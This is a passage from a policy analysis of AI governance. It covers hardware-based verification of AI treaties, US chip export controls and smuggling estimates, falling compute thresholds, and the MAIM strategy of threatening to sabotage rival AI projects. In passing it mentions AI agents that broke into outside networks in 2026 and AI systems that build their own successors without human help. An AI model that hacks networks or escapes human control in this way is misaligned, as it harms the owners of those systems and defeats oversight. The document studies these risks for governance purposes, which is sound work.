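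A state would still have to trust the chips, which a rival's companies may have designed or made. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable attacker who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. A software update cannot repair such a fault. Millions of existing chips also lack the necessary features.

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and a sealed case could destroy the chip if someone tried to interfere. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

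A chip that only reports forbidden work helps to deter a government if a penalty is likely to follow, and it gives other states time to react, but it does not prevent the work. A chip that blocks forbidden work is a form of denial, and it would stop a training run whether a government ordered it or an AI agent started it on its own.

One simple version limits connections between chips. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a model in use mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Models running on these groups could answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build these groups with minor changes to existing equipment, although better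 methods of distributed training would weaken the limit. The limit would not stop an agent from hacking, which requires little more than text.

Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. If a rival state could withhold the licences, it could shut down the chips in another country's hospitals and banks as well as those in its forbidden projects. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of this power. But if the accused state were one of them, it could block action against itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can with its veto.

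### A compute limit that keeps falling

Most proposals for limiting AI set a maximum amount of compute for training. The right maximum changes over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall from *A* to *B* is

ln(*A*/*B*)/ln *g* years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP will take 10²² after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of six, the same drop takes about 2.6 years. The true rate is uncertain and may differ between capabilities. The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP and shows how many H100s could provide the necessary compute in 90 days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each.

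| Compute needed (FLOP) | Years until then, at 3 times a year | Years until then, at 6 times a year | Chips for a 90-day run | Visibility of a single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 32,000 | Usually visible from space |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3,200 | Satellites may miss it |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.6 | 320 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²² | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3 | Fits in one server |

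The project shrinks below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, after about 13 months at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. A developer could reach that size sooner by training for a year instead of 90 days, or by dividing the work among several sites. Faster chips would shrink the project further.

A treaty body could lower the limit each year to keep up. But it would then have to monitor thousands of smaller data centres, most of which would belong to universities, hospitals and companies with no interest in frontier AI. If it left the limit unchanged, developers could eventually build dangerous systems without breaking the treaty.

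Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first method to fail as the limit fell. Monitoring known chips would become more expensive but would still work, because inspectors check each chip separately. Tracking new chips from the factory would also remain useful, since so few companies make them. Every chip that disappears before tracking begins could end up in a hidden site, which is a good reason to begin early. A treaty could also restrict the research that makes training more efficient, but ideas are much harder to monitor than data centres.

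### Could anyone check China's compliance?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, said in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises about AI the way the United States had verified Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify", he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

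Sacks has a point about present capabilities, since Harack and colleagues also find that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. Epoch attributed to China 1.12 million of the chips it could not trace to a company, so inspectors would have to find many chips before they could monitor anything. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in arms control. Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the only round of US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024.

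The comparison with the Soviet Union is less persuasive, because verification does not require trust and is largely meant to replace it. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post written before Sacks's remark, makes this argument and uses Cankaya's work as an example, since neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to develop their verification methods. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that they cooperated on satellite monitoring, inspections and exchanges of missile data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, AI verification would pose no greater problems than those nuclear negotiators solved. But that conclusion concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which may account for a shrinking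 share of dangerous projects.

China's habit of publishing its models makes verification a little easier. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can test a model whose parameters are public, without special access or trust between governments. This testing can check compliance with safety standards but not with a ban on secret training, since a state violating the ban would presumably not publish the evidence.

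China would want to check the United States as well. The Associated Press quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. American companies and agencies might dislike foreign sensors in their data centres as much as their Chinese counterparts would, because inspections that prove compliance can also expose secrets.

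Whether either country would accept verification depends on what it expects to gain from AI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a treaty under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. It finds the exchange plausible if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if each would lose more from being surprised by the other than it gains from secrecy.

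Sacks is right that the United States could not confidently verify a strict limit on Chinese AI today. But his claim that verification would be impossible is much too strong for very large training runs, especially if China admitted inspectors and both countries spent several years preparing. He may well remain right about a few hundred chips in an undeclared building.

### After a breach comes to light

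A state can break an agreement openly by ordering inspectors to leave, removing their sensors and starting training the next day. Through verification, the other parties would learn of the breach almost immediately, but this would not slow the project. If the state's chips needed a licence or had limited connections, it would first have to defeat those restrictions or obtain other chips, which would lengthen its breakout time.

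Discovery may also come too late to stop a model from being copied. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a handful of chips can run a copy outside the data centre. Amodo lists proof of secure erasure among the tools that verification might need, but such proof could cover only a particular device, not copies elsewhere. Inspectors could prevent copying only if they were already monitoring the data centre's cables and doors.

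## The record of controls on chips

A state that expels its inspectors still needs enough chips to start a forbidden training run, and supply-side control tries to keep it from having them. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which provides four years of evidence on how well this works, although the American aim was to stay ahead of a rival rather than to enforce a treaty.

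### Why a few firms can cut off the supply

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and a factory uses light to print the circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The factory then mounts the processor beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Without this memory, even a good processor is of little use for large models.

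TSMC dominates production of the most advanced AI chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* puts China's share in 2025 at about 1 per cent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team notes that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American export rules also cover many foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, so Washington can forbid TSMC to supply a Chinese customer.

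Like other forms of denial, a shortage of chips stops a large training run whether or not the developer fears sanctions. Enforcing the embargo still depends on the threat of punishment, but that threat is aimed at exporters, shippers and brokers, who can be fined or imprisoned.

Denying chips to one country does not stop agents already running on permitted chips elsewhere. The agents that broke into outside networks in 2026 belonged to American companies, which could buy their hardware legally.

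### Four years of changing rules

The rules have changed often, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just within them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Wider limits cover chips that Nvidia had adapted for China |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to HBM sold separately |
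| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, needs a licence |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and Beijing later restricts imports |
| January 2026 | Washington starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need a licence |

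Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists three conditions for H200 sales to China: shipments could not exceed half of what American customers received, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

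Few of the AI chips that US officials approved for export to China arrived. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that companies applied to send China 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips, and that officials had approved 879,868 by May 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark these entries "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

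Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal. The rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so a customer just below the threshold could still train a fairly large model. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that linked data centres are counted together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing the work.

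Congress may write stricter limits into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party and committee leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or some other way to check where they are. None of the three was law at the time.

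### What happened to China's computing power

Researchers compare mixed stocks of chips in *H100-equivalents*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this measure divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. The measure doesn't account for memory or software, so it can overrate chips that are weak in either.

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, counting the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

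Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and to deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute.

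These figures do not show what China would have bought without the controls, but the licence applications are a clue. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the applications covered 3.4 million chips. Some of the applications may have been speculative, but Chinese companies evidently wanted far more chips than they had.

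The controls have had a less obvious effect on the gap between Chinese and American models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The difference in compute would suggest a longer delay. A developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about 1.8 years behind if it had to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference, assuming the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. But national totals do not show how many chips a single company can use for one model, and developers can learn from their rivals' published work.

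Some of the Chinese models also depended on the chips that the controls were meant to deny China. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 that they were trained on Blackwell chips. The parameters do not show where those chips were, so the companies may have rented them legally in another country. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. A small gap between models may therefore mean that Chinese companies used restricted chips despite the controls, that chips matter less than supporters of the controls think, or both.

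### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI based its smuggling estimate on indictments and press investigations, which allege that traders had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

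Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from guessing what share of smuggled chips investigators have detected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total is about 190,000 if investigators have detected four fifths of the traffic, 600,000 if they have detected a quarter, and 1.5 million if they have detected a tenth.

The other estimate starts with sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added chips that buyers import without a vendor. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

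The two methods' rough agreement is less reassuring because they share some evidence. The assumptions about vendors also come largely from CNAS, which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might customs classification errors. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records as well as trade data, and identified university purchases as another likely route.

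The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. It believes China has received restricted Nvidia hardware with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this could be 1.5 million chips if all were of a recent type, but SemiAnalysis has not published a count. Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant and says it amounts to less than half of one per cent in recent court cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and Nvidia has an interest in a low figure. Even a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales could be a large share of the chips China has.

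### Punishing the traders

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China. The defendants allegedly fooled auditors by displaying substitute servers and moving identification labels. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China with papers that listed Japan as their destination. Epoch AI also lists a plea deal over about 1,800 chips. Grunewald reports that the head of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, has pleaded not guilty to smuggling charges.

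Authorities have made suppliers pay large fines under related export controls. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, and Cadence agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips.

Smuggling remains attractive because it is profitable. Suppose a trader buys servers for $10 million and resells them for 1.5 to 2 times that price, a markup that Epoch AI considers possible. The profit is $5 million to $10 million. American law allows a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, here $20 million. If the authorities penalise one in four such sales, the average penalty is $5 million per sale, which cancels only the smaller profit. Any further deterrence has to come from the threat of prison, which does not reach traders inside China, where selling these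 chips is legal.

Better tracking could make detection more likely. If the authorities penalised three sales in four, the average penalty per sale would be $15 million, more than either profit. In November Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has tens of millions in service.

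An earlier audit shows how uncertain a count of chips can be. Nvidia at first found only 86,000 of the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the rest in other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but American officials still suspect that some of its chips went to China.

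The Chip Security Act might not solve this problem quickly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a tracking mechanism and let it choose periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that an operator who knew when auditors were coming could move chips beforehand. The Supermicro allegations suggest this concern is reasonable.

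### A coalition of suppliers, and a suspended model

The United States cannot secure the supply chain alone, because much of it lies in other countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on the technology supplies AI needs. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and proposes working groups, including one on cooperation across the AI supply chain.

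The declaration does not list forbidden exports or set a penalty for a member that sells them. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics had already called the wider initiative non-binding and unfocused. South Korea, where two of the three main HBM makers are based, signed the declaration. But neither Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, nor the Netherlands, the home of ASML, was among the ten signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) had listed the Netherlands as a member of Pax Silica in June.

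Governments and companies can also restrict access to finished models. In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic's models. Such restrictions work much faster than an embargo on chips, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off users immediately and restore their access later. An exported chip keeps working after relations worsen. But a rule based on nationality affects allies as well as rivals, and it limits who can use a model without making the model safer. It also cannot stop someone from using a stolen copy.

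### Why existing chips shorten breakout time

After leaving an AI treaty, a state that wants to train a forbidden model must obtain chips, unless it already has them, and then run them long enough to complete the training. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at the speed assumed earlier.

| H100s available | Time for the run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
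| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |

These are best cases for the state, because they leave out preparation and failed attempts and assume that the chips divide the work perfectly. Even so, the other parties might have little time to respond. A state with 2 million H100-equivalents, as China may have had at the end of 2025, would need only a twentieth of them to finish within a month, which is less than the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires before a party responds to a breach.

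Export controls slow the growth of the chip stock but do not remove existing chips. Waiting makes the problem worse, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Existing chips wear out, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes. But if a tenth failed each year and nobody replaced them, more than half would still work after six years. In that time, better algorithms could reduce the compute needed much further.

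The parties to a treaty could leave existing chips in place and monitor them. Hospitals, universities and businesses could then keep using them, and inspectors would notice a forbidden run sooner. However, breakout time would stay short, because a state could expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

An agreement could instead limit how many chips each state may keep, as the 2015 Iran agreement did with centrifuges. Cutting a stock of 100,000 chips by two thirds would extend the run in the table from 29 days to 87. The limit would work only if inspectors could find nearly all the chips and the state could not quickly buy or make more.

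Dismantling the stock of chips would lengthen breakout time most, but it would destroy valuable equipment and make hidden chips more important. A secret store of 10,000 chips gives a state little advantage over a rival that openly holds a million, but it could be the largest in the world if everyone else has destroyed theirs. Countries with chip factories could also rebuild sooner, so others might see dismantling as a way to preserve those countries' lead.

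MIRI's proposal combines monitoring with dismantling when a state withdraws. States would gather their chips in supervised data centres, and a state that withdrew would spend 12 months helping to disable its chips. This would lengthen breakout time if the state cooperated. But MIRI warns that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it expected to finish before others could stop it. Such a state would have little reason to disable its chips first.

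### Could the controls defeat themselves?

Nvidia has argued that keeping American chips out of China helps its Chinese competitors. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on chipmaking tools, partly to copy them, and that factories it appears to own could soon produce more than China's current leading chipmaker. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is only one generation behind.

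Revenue is a poor guide to computing power, though, especially when buyers have few alternatives. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as the H100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Beijing also restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed them, so it wanted self-sufficiency even when foreign chips were available. The controls may have given Chinese chipmakers more customers and a stronger reason to invest, but so far those chipmakers have not closed the gap. If Chinese firms made enough HBM, supply-side control would become much less effective, both as an American policy and as part of a treaty.

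Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's signatories of forming "an exclusive small circle". VOA reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked whether the declaration would affect the coming summit, criticised closed groups but said the two governments were still in contact. Trump and Xi met a few days later and discussed AI. Their meeting shows that controls and talks can coexist, but not whether China would have offered more without the controls. Washington could trade looser controls for Chinese commitments. If Congress fixed the controls in law, Washington would have less to offer, but a promise to keep them in place would be more believable.

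The main objection for a treaty is that these controls do not bind the state that imposes them. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and no other government limits its supply of chips. It can also relax the rules when its interests change. The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold their products from the United States, but they would be reluctant to because they depend on it for defence or technology. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China jointly lead a coalition that monitors chips in both countries. This would answer the objection, but the United States would have to accept limits that it now places only on others.

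Chip controls are weakest against models that already exist. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and a company that cannot legally buy a Blackwell chip may still be able to run such a model on older hardware. A chip shortage would only limit how many copies the company could run at once and make it harder to train a more capable successor.

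## Analyses of threats to disable AI projects

A state that already has enough chips can start a forbidden project at once, and its rivals may then consider disabling the project by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the prospect of such an attack could keep states from racing to superintelligence. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

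Under MAIM, states would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways China might attack an American project: cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, missile strikes, and finally a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continent.

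Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a forecast of how great powers will behave anyway and partly as a situation that needs stabilising. They want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, agree on ways to verify each other's projects, and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

Threatening to disable an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial, because the target would lose the project itself. The threat becomes punishment near the top of the escalation ladder, where attacks would hit power grids or other assets that the project does not need. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, provided that it makes the project almost certain to fail. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do this, and expects states that rely on MAIM to drift towards punishment.

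### Recognising a bid for dominance

A threat to attack needs a trigger that the attacker can observe. Hendrycks has proposed using an *intelligence recursion* as the trigger, in which thousands of AI systems research and build their own successors without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time, since the same systems might move from permitted programming work to developing a decisive weapon before anyone outside noticed. A developer could also approach the trigger in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its training ends.

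Foreign observers know less about an AI project's progress than its developers do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms may matter just as much. American officials said DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model that needed comparatively little hardware, surprised them in January 2025.

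Failing to detect a real bid for dominance or mistaking a harmless project for one could be disastrous. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid, and intelligence services recognise 80 per cent of the real bids but also mistake 10 per cent of the harmless projects for bids. Among 100 projects they would raise four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about 70 per cent of their alarms would be wrong. A state that knew its rival's intelligence was this unreliable might strike first to avoid being attacked by mistake.

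Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a recursion would take place inside a company's data centre, and rivals might be unsure whether anything had happened.

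Inspections would reduce this uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish conduct it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but this would look like blackmail.

MIRI would move the trigger to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to observe. States would then be deterring advanced AI development as a whole, and would have to give up some of its benefits. They would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

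### Disabling a project

Sabotage may do less damage than threatened. Developers track a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Operators who spotted a similar attack on their chips could cut the power before it spread.

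Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how vulnerable current projects are. The largest data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all these threats would take money and time that its developer would rather spend on research.

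The two sides partly disagree about what would count as success. If sabotage destroyed a third of each month's work, a project that needed 12 months would take 18. States could use the extra six months to negotiate, but a government convinced that the project would bring it dominance might continue anyway.

The war between Iran and the United States provides some evidence on physical attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war, although it is less clear that Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

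Amazon divides each region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports significant disruption to financial and other services in the region. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) found the effects local and limited compared with earlier software failures at AWS, which had spread worldwide. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

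The damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that some customers' data was permanently lost. In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

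These attacks show that drones can put a large, undefended data centre out of action for half a year. They provide much less evidence about whether an attack could end an AI project, because a developer could keep copies of its model in several regions and resume training wherever it had enough chips. The attacks did not test deterrence, since Iran was already at war and was not demanding that anyone stop developing AI. A strike on the territory of a nuclear power would also carry risks that Iran did not face in the Emirates.

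### Willingness to attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that fear of escalation might deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI projects. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation. It could also protect and conceal its projects so that an attacker would doubt that sabotage would succeed.

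American leaders might also think China was bluffing, since it did not act on many of its past "final warnings." Delaney thinks gradual escalation could overcome this doubt, because each step would show that China was serious. Gradual escalation would also give the United States time to respond in kind, so it could lead to war as well as to a settlement.

Governments currently regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. Bombing a data centre would be difficult to justify legally, however. Countermeasures under international law cannot involve force, so the attacking state would have to claim self-defence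 against a project that had not yet attacked anyone.

### Stakes and assurances

Even a believable threat may not deter a government if the prize is large. Suppose its project has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes. The government gives up the project only if the probability that rivals disable it exceeds 1 − *c*/(0.5*W*), where *c* is the remaining cost of the project and *W* is the value of the prize.

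| Value of the prize (*W*) | Remaining cost (*c*) | Chance of sabotage succeeding must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.8% |

If rivals had only an 80 per cent chance of stopping a project with a prize of 1,000 and a remaining cost of 10, the project would still be worth 90 on average. To discourage it, they would have to add a punishment greater than about 113 each time their sabotage succeeded. A large prize therefore pushes states from denial towards punishment.

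The table also illustrates an objection from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails, especially if it has already paid most of the cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats against a recursion could steer the state towards less dangerous methods, and defending the project would use up its resources. A state that refused inspections and fortified its data centres despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying that threats would prevent the race, and the other states would still face a rival that they may actually have to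 attack.

A threat must also come with a promise that a state will be safe if it halts its project. If the state expects sabotage even after it halts, or expects its rivals to race ahead, it gains little by halting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. The United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without this safeguard, but it might not want to restrict itself in this way.

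Covert sabotage makes assurance harder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent regardless of who is behind it. But a state that had halted its most dangerous work and then suffered an unexplained failure in a data centre would not know whether its rival had broken a promise not to attack, and might resume the work in secret.

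### Wargames, models and forecasts

In games about AI, players have turned to sabotage more readily than restraint. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

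MIRI's essay describes other tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. The sabotage slowed AI development in both countries. The essay's author had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop it, but acknowledges that the sample is small. One of these exercises was probably also Intelligence Rising, in which case the two accounts are not independent.

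If ten games produced no halt, the true rate of halts could still be about one in four. A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that designers and referees decide how much damage sabotage does. If they assume that a damaged project recovers within months, playing the game cannot show whether that is true. Players also risk nothing by ordering a strike. Planners can use games to find options and misunderstandings they had overlooked, but not to establish how often sabotage would work or lead to war.

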